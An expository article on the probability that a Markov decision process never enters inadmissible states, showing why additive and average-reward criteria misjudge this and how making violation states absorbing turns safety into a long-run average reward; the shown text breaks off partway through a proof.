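# Absorbing violation states and the probability of staying safe forever in Markov decision processes

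## What does it mean for a random system to stay safe forever?

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of a system that moves in steps, partly at random and partly under someone's control. MDPs came out of operations research in the 1950s, and people now use them in robotics, health care, telecommunications, ecology and much of machine learning. Safety rules for such systems often require that the system never enter certain states, such as a drone hitting a wall or a reactor passing a certain temperature. Because the system is random, an engineer can rarely guarantee this, so the useful quantity is the probability that the system stays out of those states forever. This probability does not fit easily into the usual mathematics of MDPs, which adds up rewards step by step, because it depends on the system's whole run.

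### A robot near a ledge

Take a small robot on a wet, flat roof. It can stand on square 3, which lies against a wall, on square 2, on square 1, which runs along the ledge, or on square 0, a lower roof just past the ledge. A ramp leads from square 0 back up to square 1. At each step the controller picks one of two actions, "hold" or "drive inward", and the wet surface does the rest:

- On square 3 the brakes grip, and the robot stays where it is.
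- On square 2, driving inward takes the robot to square 3 with probability 0.9. Otherwise it slides back to square 1.
- On square 1, driving inward takes it to square 2 with probability 0.8. Otherwise it goes over the ledge.
- Holding on square 1 or 2 works with probability 0.9. Otherwise the robot slides one square outward.

This is already an MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the present state and action. These probabilities depend on nothing else, which is called the Markov property. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this property as making the state a sufficient summary of the past. Whoever builds the model therefore has to include in the state everything from the past that affects what happens next. If worn tyres slipped more, for example, the state would have to include tyre wear.

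A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023), a policy can in general use the whole history of states. It is Markov if at each step it uses only the present state, and stationary if the rule is also the same at every step. "Drive inward until square 3" is stationary. "Hold for ten steps, then drive inward" is Markov but not stationary, because it changes with time. "Drive inward after the second slide" needs the history. Any of these rules may also involve a coin toss.

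With a policy and a starting state fixed, each run of luck produces one trajectory, the sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. The admissible set C contains the states that satisfy the constraint, here squares 1, 2 and 3. A violation is any visit to a state outside C, however short, so the ramp does not undo a fall. The first exit time τ is the first step at which the system is outside C, and τ is infinite if that never happens. The safety probability is then

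P(τ = ∞) = P(xₖ is in C for every k = 0, 1, 2, …).

The probability of staying safe forever depends on both the starting square and the policy. A robot that holds on square 1 forever has a safety probability of zero, because it has a one-in-ten chance of sliding off at each step and eventually will. A robot that always drives inward does much better. Let v₁ and v₂ be its safety probabilities from squares 1 and 2. From square 2 it either reaches the wall or slides to square 1, so v₂ = 0.9 + 0.1·v₁. From square 1 it either reaches square 2 or falls, so v₁ = 0.8·v₂. Solving these equations gives about 0.98 from square 2 and 0.78 from square 1. No other policy does better, since each step spent holding near the ledge only adds another chance of sliding on the wet roof.

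### Finite and infinite horizons

Many safety requirements apply only for a limited time. A requirement for a delivery robot, for example, might cover only the twenty minutes a delivery takes. For a horizon of n steps, the relevant number is P(τ > n), the probability that no violation has occurred up to and including step n. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, accept that such finite guarantees are often enough for mission-like tasks, but argue that other applications need the system to stay inside the safe set for its entire operation, with no specified end time.

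As n grows, P(τ > n) never rises, and its limit is P(τ = ∞). But we can infer little about the limit from a high value at one horizon. Suppose a machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation at every step, whatever happened before. It gets through 100 steps with probability 0.90, 1,000 steps with probability 0.37, and 10,000 steps with a probability of about one in 22,000. Its probability of staying safe forever is zero. The robot that drives inward from square 2, by contrast, faces most of its risk in the first few steps and none once it reaches the wall, so its P(τ > n) levels off near 0.98.

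Wu and colleagues face the same gap when they try to certify safety from data. A finite sample of disturbances constrains only finitely many steps, but safety over all time requires control over every step at once, so finite-horizon methods cannot be applied unchanged.

Often the engineer wants to know which starting states are good enough. Given a required level α between 0 and 1, the α-safe set is

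K(α) = the states from which some policy achieves P(τ = ∞) ≥ α.

Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, define the set this way and note that it cannot shrink as α falls. On the roof, K(1) contains only square 3, K(0.95) adds square 2, and K(0.75) contains all three admissible squares. So a state can be admissible without being a safe place to start. Square 1 satisfies the constraint now, but no controller can keep the robot on the roof from there with probability 0.9. Membership requires only that some policy meet the threshold. Square 2 belongs to K(0.95) because such a policy exists, but a robot that always holds there will eventually go over the edge.

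Notation and terminology vary enough between papers to confuse readers. In *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020), α is the tolerated risk, so the safe set for α = 0.05 requires a safety probability of at least 0.95. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, use a finite horizon and call the corresponding set the probabilistic maximum invariant set.

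### Three ways of adding up rewards

The usual way to say what a controller should achieve is to attach a reward to each step and add the rewards up. Write rₖ for the reward at step k and E for the expected value over all trajectories. Three criteria dominate, and *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets them side by side, in terms of costs instead of rewards:

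- Total reward over n steps: E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁].
- Discounted reward: E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.
- Long-run average reward, or gain: the limit of (1/n)·E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁] as n grows without bound.

Without a horizon, the total reward may be infinite. Discounting avoids this by giving later rewards less weight, but a small discount factor γ makes the controller favor immediate rewards. Averaging over time also avoids it, but rewards from any finite initial period don't affect the long-run average.

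It helps to have a problem in one of these forms. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) describes discounted and average reward as the canonical objectives for which planning in an ordinary MDP takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the model. Optimal policies can also be simple, as *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) restates the classical result that a single stationary policy with no random choices achieves the optimal gain from every starting state of a finite MDP.

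The obvious reward for safety is 1 at each step the system spends in C and 0 at each step outside. The expected reward at step k is then pₖ, the probability that xₖ is in C. Expected values add even when the steps influence one another, so the three criteria depend on the process only through these probabilities. They become, in order, p₀ + p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁, p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + …, and the long-run average of the pₖ.

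The same holds for any other reward on states. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the discounted criterion as an average over an "occupation measure", the discounted fraction of time that the system spends in each state. This measure depends only on the probability of being in each state at each step, taken separately, so it is the same whether the bad steps fall on the same trajectories or on different ones.

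### Equal odds at every step

That difference can determine whether a system stays safe. Suppose a crane sets a robot down on the roof with probability 0.9 and on the lower roof with probability 0.1. In one version, the crane does this once, and the robot locks its brakes and stays there forever. In another, the crane picks the robot up at every step and sets it down again with the same probabilities, regardless of where it was before.

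| | One draw, then brakes | A fresh draw at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being in C at any given step | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total reward over n steps | 0.9n | 0.9n |
| Discounted reward | 0.9/(1 − γ) | 0.9/(1 − γ) |
| Long-run average reward | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of no violation in 10 steps | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Probability of no violation in 50 steps | 0.9 | 0.005 |
| Probability of no violation ever | 0.9 | 0 |

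All three criteria give the two robots identical scores, even though one is safe forever with probability 0.9 and the other is certain to end up on the lower roof again and again.

A heavier penalty for inadmissible states cannot distinguish the two robots. Both fit into a single MDP with two states, on the roof and off it, and two actions, "stay" and "draw again". Whatever rewards a designer assigns to the two states, always staying and always drawing again earn the same expected reward at every step, and therefore the same expected total, discounted sum and average. A bonus on the action "stay" would separate them, but only a designer who already knew which action was safer would think of adding it.

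The probability of staying safe can be even lower than with independent draws. Suppose a robot starts on a random square of a ten-square loop and moves one square per step, and one of the squares lies off the roof. It is admissible at any given step with probability 0.9, but it is certain to commit a violation within ten steps. So if we know only that a system is admissible with probability 0.9 at each of ten steps, its probability of being admissible at all ten could be anything from 0 to 0.9.

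Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, show that if each of N steps is admissible with probability at least s, the whole mission is safe with probability at least 1 − N + Ns. This follows from Boole's inequality, by which the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. With s = 0.9, the guaranteed probability falls to zero at N = 10. To guarantee 0.9 over a thousand steps, s must be at least 0.9999, and the required s approaches 1 as the mission gets longer. Wang and Gros attribute the problem to the correlation over time between violations, which constraints on single steps ignore.

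A policy that stays in the safe set throughout with high probability must also do well on the step-by-step averages. But in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) note that this is "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. They get a sufficient condition by tightening the requirement on the averages.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same method to train a humanoid robot and a drone. If the expected number of inadmissible steps in an episode is at most δ, then the probability of any violation in that episode is at most δ. Their simulated humanoid acts 50 times a second in ten-second episodes, so a tolerated risk of 5 percent per episode would allow an average risk of only about one in ten thousand per step. They still used this additive condition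 in their experiments because using the whole-episode condition directly tended to stall learning. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that most earlier work approximates the whole-trajectory condition or adds assumptions.

The additive version can also be far too strict. A robot that lands on the lower roof and locks its brakes keeps accumulating inadmissible steps forever, so the expected number of these steps grows without bound, even though the probability of ever violating the constraint stays at 0.1.

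Step-by-step averages are still a reasonable measure for some systems. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, give the example of a building that reaches 26 °C in summer instead of the nominal 23 °C. The temperature comes back down, so it is reasonable to limit the share of time that people spend too warm. They contrast this with an airline planning fuel-efficient routes, where a single crash is a permanent failure.

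### A product where the tools want a sum

The mathematical form of the difficulty is short. Let 1(xₖ) equal 1 if xₖ is in C and 0 otherwise. Safety up to step n, as Schmid and Lygeros write it, is the expected value of a product,

P(τ > n) = E[1(x₀) · 1(x₁) · … · 1(xₙ)],

and one zero anywhere makes the whole product zero. The expected value of a sum needs only the separate probabilities pₖ. The expected value of a product needs to know how the steps hang together.

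Existing methods for MDPs with constraints require the constraints to be additive or independent, and Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, conclude that a condition on a whole mission fits neither form. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, describe the same obstacle in dynamic programming, the standard technique of working backwards from the last step. Dynamic programming requires the present state to contain all the information needed, but the final value of the product depends on every earlier state.

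If safety is the only aim and the horizon is fixed, a recursion that multiplies instead of adding can compute the expected product exactly, working backward from the last step. An infinite horizon has no last step, so the recursion can only approach the value as a limit. Omidi and colleagues keep the average-reward criterion and change the model so that no trajectory can recover from a violation. Any such fix has to let tools that work on one step at a time evaluate a condition on the whole trajectory.

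## Why must a trajectory that leaves and returns still count as a violation?

If the robot slides over the ledge to square 0, it can drive up the ramp to square 1 and try again for the wall. Because it can keep trying, a robot that always drives inward reaches the wall with probability one from any square. Its long-run share of time on the roof is therefore exactly 1. But its safety probability from square 1 is only 0.78, because in 22 percent of runs it falls at least once before reaching the wall.

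"The robot never leaves the roof" is a statement about every step of the run, so one step on the lower roof makes it false, and no later step can change that. After the robot returns by the ramp, a weaker statement is true, that it has not fallen since.

A robot that started on square 1 and a robot that fell and has just come back up the ramp are in the same state, and each has a 0.78 chance of not falling from then on. This is the probability of a safe run for the first robot, but the second robot's probability is zero because it has already fallen. A method that uses only the present state cannot distinguish the two, so the designer has to either remove the ramp from the model or add a record of the fall to the state.

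### Violations that no continuation can mend

Computer scientists needed the same distinction to prove things about concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of all sequences that satisfy it. Write σ for an execution and σᵢ for its first i states. P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P,

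there is an i such that σᵢ followed by β is outside P, for every infinite continuation β.

When an execution violates a safety property, some finite beginning of it is enough to establish the violation, whatever happens afterward. Informally, a safety property rules out a "bad thing", which Alpern and Schneider call irremediable. They require only that it happen at an identifiable point. One of their examples is mutual exclusion, which forbids two processes from being in critical sections of their code at the same time. If two processes are in critical sections together, the program has violated mutual exclusion, even if one of them leaves immediately.

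"Always in C" fits this definition. If a trajectory first leaves C at time τ, every continuation of its path up to and including τ contains the inadmissible state x_τ and therefore violates the requirement.

Alpern and Schneider contrast safety with liveness, which requires that something good eventually happen. Every finite beginning can still be continued in a way that satisfies a liveness property. For example, if the requirement is "the robot eventually reaches the wall", the ramp helps because a fall only delays success. They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. If the requirement is "reach the wall without ever falling", the ramp can still help a fallen robot reach the wall, but it can't undo the violation of "never fall".

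The long-run share of time in C does not behave like a safety property. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) extends safety and liveness from yes-or-no properties to numbers. Its "ghost monitor" is an imagined device that reads a run one observation at a time and rejects a hypothesis as soon as no continuation could make it true. The monitor can reject "the robot never leaves the roof" at the first fall. However many falls it has seen, it can never reject "the long-run share of time on the roof is at least 0.95", because the robot might stay on the roof from then on, and it can never reject "at most 0.95" either.

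A finite beginning has no effect on a long-run average. Boker and colleagues call such quantities prefix-independent and prove that they are all liveness properties in their sense.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a family of methods from control engineering, also counts a trajectory as unsafe if it enters the failure set and then leaves. These methods find the starting states from which a controller can keep a system out of the failure set, even against the worst disturbances. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) scores a trajectory by its lowest signed distance from the failure set, where a distance of zero or less means that the system is in the set. Suppose a drone's successive signed distances are 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.6 metres. Its score is −0.1, so the trajectory is unsafe even though it ends 0.6 metres outside the failure set.

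Checking only the final state would miss a trajectory that leaves the safe set and returns. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of these methods, distinguishes the reachable set from the reachable tube. The set contains the states from which a system can be in the target at exactly the final time, while the tube contains those from which it can be there at some time within the horizon. Safety analysis needs the tube. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) explains that the equations produce it using a "freezing" operator, which prevents a trajectory's value from rising back above zero after the trajectory enters the target. Without this operator, a trajectory could enter the target, leave, and end up with the same value as one that had never been there.

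### When returns reverse the choice

If a model gives credit for returning, the best policy can turn out to be the least safe one. Suppose a robot has to move from the roof to a terrace, where it will then stay. It has two ways of getting there:

- Action A drives across the lower roof. The robot spends one step there for certain, then reaches the terrace and stays forever.
- Action B uses a hoist. With probability 0.9 the hoist puts the robot on the terrace for good, and with probability 0.1 it drops the robot into a shaft, also for good.

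The terrace is admissible, while the lower roof and the shaft are not.

| | A: across the lower roof | B: by hoist |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of time in C, with returns allowed | 1 | 0.9 |
| Expected inadmissible steps in the 1,000 steps after the start | 1 | 100 |
| Safety probability | 0 | 0.9 |

If the requirement is never to leave C, B is the right choice, but a controller that maximizes time in C will choose A, which leaves C on every run.

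A larger penalty for violations makes this worse. Suppose each admissible step has reward 1 and each inadmissible step has reward −M. Action A always violates the constraint, but only for one step, which doesn't affect the long-run average, so A's average is 1 for any M. B's average is 0.9 − 0.1M, so A's advantage over B grows as M increases.

With discounted reward, A scores higher than B when the discount factor γ is above 0.9 and lower when γ is below 0.9, for any positive M. The choice between a certain violation and a probably safe run then depends on γ, which has nothing to do with roofs or hoists.

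The ranking changes if steps after the first violation earn nothing. Action A's long-run average is then 0 and B's is still 0.9, which equal their safety probabilities. Omidi and colleagues say they change the transitions out of inadmissible states because a trajectory could otherwise return to C.

### Admissible 99 percent of the time

A system that rarely leaves C can still be certain to leave it eventually. Suppose a system with no choice of actions leaves C with probability 0.01 at each step in C and always returns at the next step. It spends an average of 100 steps in C for each step outside, so its long-run share of time in C is 100/101, or about 99 percent. Yet it stays in C for 100 steps with probability 0.37, for 500 steps with probability 0.007, and forever with probability zero.

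As with the robots under the crane, systems with the same long-run share can carry very different risks. A second system might leave C with probability one in 10,000 per step and then stay out for 100 steps on average. Its long-run share is the same, but it gets through 100 steps without a violation with probability 0.99, although it will still leave C eventually.

### Counting the bad steps

Adding up inadmissible steps, instead of averaging them over time, keeps a single excursion in the total, but the expected total can also rank policies wrongly. Suppose that one policy has a probability of 0.1 of exactly one inadmissible step, and another has a probability of 0.01 of fifty. The first policy is ten times as likely to commit a violation, but it looks five times better because its expected number of inadmissible steps is 0.1 and the second policy's is 0.5.

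If N is the number of inadmissible steps, then

E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) × E[N | N ≥ 1].

The first factor is the probability of any violation, and the second is the average number of bad steps on trajectories with at least one bad step. A policy can lower the expected count by shortening its violations without making them rarer.

Capping the expected count, as Mestres and colleagues do, is conservative, so it can rule out good policies. If the tolerated risk is 0.05 and the designer caps the expected count at 0.05, both policies above fail, though the second has a true risk of only 0.01. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) reports experiments showing that constraining such a bound can produce a policy significantly safer than the designer required. The extra caution usually reduces performance.

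Constraints on the expected cost of a whole episode can let good steps offset bad ones, as *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) points out. Suppose each step contributes its cost minus a threshold of 0.5. Nine steps at a cost of 0.4 and one at the maximum cost of 1 then add up to −0.4, so the episode passes despite the one bad step. Xiong and colleagues count only the amount above the threshold, so steps below it can't offset steps above it. Their feasible policies are those with zero probability of reaching an unsafe state during an episode.

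### Reliability and availability

Engineers who study failures have separate names for the two quantities. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines availability as "readiness for correct service" and reliability as "continuity of correct service". Repair after an outage restores readiness but cannot restore continuity, because the service has already been interrupted.

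*Reliability and Availability Engineering* (Trivedi and Bobbio, 2017) divides a system's states into "up" and "down". An availability model has transitions in both directions, because systems fail and engineers repair them. A reliability model has no transitions from down to up. If up states have a reward of 1 and down states have a reward of 0, the expected reward at time t in the reliability model is the probability that the system has worked continuously until then.

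The fraction of time a system is up can be much higher than its probability of getting through a given period without a failure. In one of Trivedi and Bobbio's examples, components fail on average once per year of operation (8,760 hours) and take two hours on average to repair. A single such component is up 99.98 percent of the time, but its probability of running for a full year without a failure is 0.37.

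Some repairs do improve reliability. If a system has two of these components and needs only one, engineers can repair the first while the second keeps the system running. Without repairs, the average time until both are down is 1.5 years. With repairs, Trivedi and Bobbio's equations give about 2,190 years. The reliability model leaves out only repairs made after the whole system has gone down. Similarly, the robot can slide from square 2 to square 1 and drive back without a violation because both squares are admissible, but if it leaves C, returning does not undo the violation.

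Trivedi and Bobbio study reliability over finite times because the repairable systems they consider all fail eventually, however good the repairs. The robot on the roof may never fail, because it can reach a wall where the risk ends.

### Returns that exist only in the model

A return may also be an artefact of the model. Omidi and colleagues test their method on the double integrator, a standard model of a point that a controller pushes back and forth along a line. Their time step is 0.1, so the position changes by a tenth of the velocity at each step, and the controller can change the velocity by up to 0.2 per step. Admissible positions run from 0 to 4.

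Suppose the limit at 4 represents a brick wall. The point is at 3.98, moving toward the wall at a speed of 0.5, and the controller brakes as hard as it can. Without random disturbances, the next positions are 4.03, 4.06, 4.07, 4.06, 4.03 and 3.98. The point spends five steps inside the wall and comes out undamaged, because the equations describe motion in open space and don't model collisions. A long-run average would still count the point's later steps within the limit as safe, even though a real vehicle would have been wrecked.

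The safety probability depends only on what happens from admissible states, including the chance that the next state lies outside the admissible set C. Two models that agree on this give the same safety probability, whatever they assume about states outside C. A modeller can therefore compute the probability of avoiding a crash without accurately modelling the crash itself.

### Harm that can be undone

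Many harms are reversible, and for these the strict rule can seem perverse. The safety probability treats a vaccine refrigerator that is one degree too warm for a minute the same as one that fails for a week, because both have violated the temperature limit. Avižienis and colleagues define dependability more leniently, as the ability to avoid failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable", and expect the specification to set the acceptable frequency and severity. They reserve "safety" for the absence of catastrophic consequences. In their terms, a short outage that hurts nobody is a lapse in reliability, but the system may still be safe.

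Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, go further and define safety as the ability to return. They choose a home state and imagine someone recalling the system at a random time. A policy is δ-safe if, after the recall, some return policy brings the system home with probability at least δ. In one of their examples, a careful skier avoids a valley that has no lift back up. They call an environment ergodic if a suitable policy can reach any state from any other, so, informally, any mistake "can be forgiven eventually". They argue that most physical systems are not ergodic. For example, a helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot recover on its own.

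Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety and the safety probability can give opposite results. Let square 2 on the roof be home. Under their definition, falling off the ledge is safe, because the robot can drive up the ramp and try again until it gets home. Driving to the wall is unsafe, because the brakes grip there and the robot never comes back. This suits their purpose, exploration, because a robot stuck at the wall can't explore any further. It makes less sense if there are people on the lower roof, whom a falling robot could hit.

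The strict rule also has a side effect when a controller minimizes cost as well as risk. In a 2023 example by Schmid and colleagues, a vehicle that enters a restricted area keeps driving through it, because the run already counts as unsafe and only the cost still matters. This behavior is wrong if each further step in the area does more harm.

These are good reasons to choose a different requirement, but they don't change what "never leave C" means. Long-run averages are also a poor way to express them, since a share of 99 percent is compatible with a hundred one-step excursions or with one excursion of a hundred steps. If duration or damage is what matters, the designer can put it into the state. Let d(x) be the damage done by one step in state x, and let D be the running total:

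Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ + d(xₖ).

The pair (x, D) contains everything needed to predict the next pair, so it can serve as the state of a larger MDP. The designer then calls a pair inadmissible only if D exceeds a limit. A short visit outside the original C is allowed, and a violation means that too much damage has accumulated. If the damage heals, D can shrink at each step, for example by a tenth. Crossing the limit is still irreparable in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because "D never exceeds the limit" stays false even if D later falls.

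*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a constraint of this kind from earlier work, in which each trajectory's discounted sum of costs must stay within a threshold with probability one. A limit on expected cost, by contrast, allows a few disastrous trajectories if enough others have low costs.

The choice of what to remember can change the answer entirely. Take again the system that leaves C with probability 0.01 per step and always returns at the next one:

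| Requirement | Probability over 100 steps | Probability forever |
|---|---|---|
| Never outside C | 0.37 | 0 |
| At most three steps outside C in total | about 0.98 | 0 |
| Never two steps in a row outside C | 1 | 1 |

The second requirement needs a counter that keeps rising, and because the excursions never stop, any fixed allowance eventually runs out. The third needs a counter that returns to zero whenever the system comes back. Action A, the drive across the lower roof, also meets the third requirement with certainty. So if one step on the lower roof does no harm, A is the better choice, and the designer was wrong to declare every visit there inadmissible.

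This extra memory makes the model larger. A counter that allows m steps outside C multiplies the number of states by roughly m + 1, and a continuous measure of damage has to be rounded to a manageable number of levels.

A limit on the long-run share of time spent outside C, such as at most 1 percent, cannot be written this way. Boker and colleagues' result implies that no finite beginning of a run can break such a limit, so the model could never mark a run as failed at any particular moment. The designer can replace it with a daily limit, such as fifteen minutes outside C, which a run would break at a definite moment. If the long-run share is what matters, the ordinary average reward with returns allowed already measures it.

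## How does making violations absorbing turn safety into an average reward?

Omidi and colleagues change the model by removing every way back into C, so that the long-run average reward measures safety. On the roof, this means removing the ramp. A robot that falls to square 0 then stays there forever and earns nothing more, so it cannot make up for the fall later. Squares 1, 2 and 3 stay the same. In the changed model, the long-run average reward equals the probability that the robot never falls.

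### The modified model

Let Q(y | x, a) be the probability that the original system moves from state x to state y under action a. The modified model has the same states and actions, but its transition probabilities Q′ follow two rules:

- If x is in C, then Q′(y | x, a) = Q(y | x, a) for every y.
- If x is outside C, then Q′(x | x, a) = 1, so the system stays at x whatever the controller does.

The reward at each step is 1 if the present state is in C and 0 otherwise. This is still an ordinary MDP.

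Only the model changes. The real robot can still drive up the ramp after a fall.

The table below shows a robot that starts on square 1 and always drives inward. We assume that driving up the ramp takes one step and always succeeds.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being on the roof, with the ramp | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.944 | 1 | 0.984 | 1 |
| Probability of being on the roof, without the ramp | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
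| Probability of no fall so far | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.783 | 0.783 |

With the ramp in the model, the probability that the robot is on the roof recovers after each dip and tends to 1. Without the ramp, this probability equals, at every step, the probability that the robot has not yet fallen, and both tend to 0.7826, the robot's safety probability from square 1.

### Why the gain equals the safety probability

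The same holds for every MDP and every policy, including randomized and history-dependent policies. For a fixed policy and a fixed starting state in C, let xₖ be the state of the original system at step k, and zₖ the state of the modified system.

The two systems behave identically up to the first exit from C. The probability of a path is a product with two factors per step: the probability that the policy picks the action, given the path so far, and the probability that this action leads to the next state. If the path stays in C until its last state, every step starts from an admissible state, where Q and Q′ agree, so the path has the same probability in both systems. Summing these probabilities over all paths that first leave C at step k gives the same P(τ = k) in both systems. This holds for every k, so P(τ = ∞) is the same too.

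In the modified model, the system is outside C at step k exactly when it has left C by step k. A system that is outside C has obviously left. A system that left earlier could not return, so it is still outside. Therefore

P(zₖ is in C) = P(τ > k).

The left side of this equation concerns a single step and the right side concerns every step up to k, so a reward that depends on only one step at a time can measure a property of the whole trajectory.

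The expected reward at step k is P(zₖ is in C), so it converges to P(τ = ∞) as k grows, as P(τ > k) does.

Finally, if a sequence converges, its running averages converge to the same limit. All but finitely many terms are as close to the limit as we like, and the exceptions count for less and less as the average covers more steps. The gain of the modified model is therefore

g = lim (1/N) · [P(τ > 0) + P(τ > 1) + … + P(τ > N − 1)] = P(τ = ∞).

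On the roof, the robot's average expected reward is 0.808 over the first 10 steps and 0.7829 over the first 1,000. The early steps add a total of about 0.26 above the limiting rate because the robot has had little time to fall. Divided by N, this total goes to zero as N grows. The total is called the bias in the theory of average rewards.

If the model allows returns, the equation P(zₖ is in C) = P(τ > k) fails. For the original system,

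P(xₖ is in C) = P(τ > k) + P(the system has left C and is back at step k).

At step 2 in the table, the last term is 0.2 because a robot that fell at step 1 has just come back up. The long-run average still exists in this example, but it includes robots that fell and came back up. In general, the share of time in C is only an upper bound on the safety probability.

The proof still works if the system moves between inadmissible states, as long as it never returns to an admissible one. For example, the robot could slide among ten squares on the lower roof, provided that none of them led back up. Self-loops are the simplest way to rule out a return.

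### The best policy

The equality holds for each policy separately, so the policies with the highest gain are also the safest ones. If g*(x) is the highest gain from state x, then

K(α) = the states x with g*(x) ≥ α.

A single calculation of g* therefore gives the α-safe set for every α at once.

Omidi and colleagues' 2025 result covered only deterministic stationary policies, which left open whether a policy with memory could do better. Omidi, Begum and colleagues prove the equality for all history-dependent policies, deterministic or randomized, in a follow-up paper, *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* (2026). They then use a classical theorem on finite MDPs to show that a single deterministic stationary policy is the safest from every starting state, so memory doesn't help if avoiding violations is the only aim.

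For some rewards and policies, the running average never converges. For example, a policy could spend 10 steps in C, then 100 outside, then 1,000 inside, and so on, so that the average keeps swinging up and down. The 2025 paper defines the gain as the upper limit of these swings, and the 2026 follow-up uses the lower limit. The follow-up also shows that the two definitions agree in the modified model, because the average always converges there.

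### Earlier versions of the idea

Most of this argument appears in *On reachability of Markov chains* (Ávila and Junca, 2018), a preprint that became a journal article in 2021. Ávila and Junca wanted to find the starting states from which a controller can bring a system into a target set A. They call A closed under a policy if the system never leaves A once it enters. They prove that if A is closed and the reward is 1 in A and 0 elsewhere, the long-run average reward equals the probability of ever reaching A. The proof shows that, apart from events of probability zero, the system is in A at step k exactly when it has reached A by step k, and then takes averages. It allows a countably infinite number of states.

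The safety result follows if A is the set of inadmissible states. In the modified model, A is closed under every policy, so the long-run share of time spent in A is the probability of ever violating the constraint. Subtracting this probability from 1 gives the probability of staying safe forever.

Ávila and Junca also consider reaching one set while avoiding another, and they change the transition probabilities so that the system can leave neither set. In their appendix, they check path by path that this change has no effect before the first visit to either set. This comparison between the original and modified systems is required for the safety proof. The 2026 follow-up omits it because it assumes that the system cannot leave the set it should avoid.

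Ávila and Junca's theorem gives the probability of reaching the unsafe set under any policy, and subtracting it from one gives the probability of staying safe forever. The 2025 objective of Omidi and colleagues is therefore closer to a reach-avoid problem than their description suggests. They wrote that it "cannot be immediately cast as a reach-avoid problem", since they make only the unsafe set absorbing. The 2026 follow-up treats pure avoidance as a special case of the reach-avoid problem.

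If a controller can keep the system in a target set, the designer doesn't need to modify the model, because some policy that maximizes the time spent there will keep the system there once it arrives. Ávila and Junca prove that considering only such policies loses nothing. But after a violation, a policy that maximizes time in C will take the system out of the inadmissible states as soon as possible, so the designer has to modify the model to prevent the system from returning to C.

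Computer scientists studying games had noted the connection between reachability and long-run averages before Ávila and Junca, who believed that they were the first to use long-run averages for reachability. *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* (2014), which concerns two players who choose their actions at the same time, briefly remarks that reachability is "a very special case" of a long-run average objective in which the target states are absorbing and have reward 1, and that the same goes for safety. Later work on games treats the step as routine. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) assumes without loss of generality that the states to reach or avoid are absorbing, since nothing after the first visit can change the outcome. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) states the construction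 as a lemma and uses it to approximate the value of reachability games.

The construction also works in partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), where the controller receives only signals about the state. In *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026) make unsafe states absorbing, give safe states a reward of 1, and add random events that either reveal the current state to the controller or send the system back to the start. If some policy is safe with probability one in the original problem, the best average reward in the modified problem is 1. Otherwise, each restart gives the system another chance to fail, and the best average is 0.

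Estimating the best average to within less than one half is therefore enough to tell whether a perfectly safe policy exists. That question is known to take exponential time in the worst case for POMDPs, so Asadi and colleagues conclude that estimating the average does too, even in their restricted class where the controller sometimes sees the state. Both problems are much easier in fully observed MDPs.

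### The longer proof of 2025

The original proof by Omidi and colleagues instead uses the set K(1) of states from which some policy is safe with probability one. One half of the proof is short. If a policy starting from x is safe with probability at least α, then the state is in C at every step with probability at least α, so the average reward is at least α.

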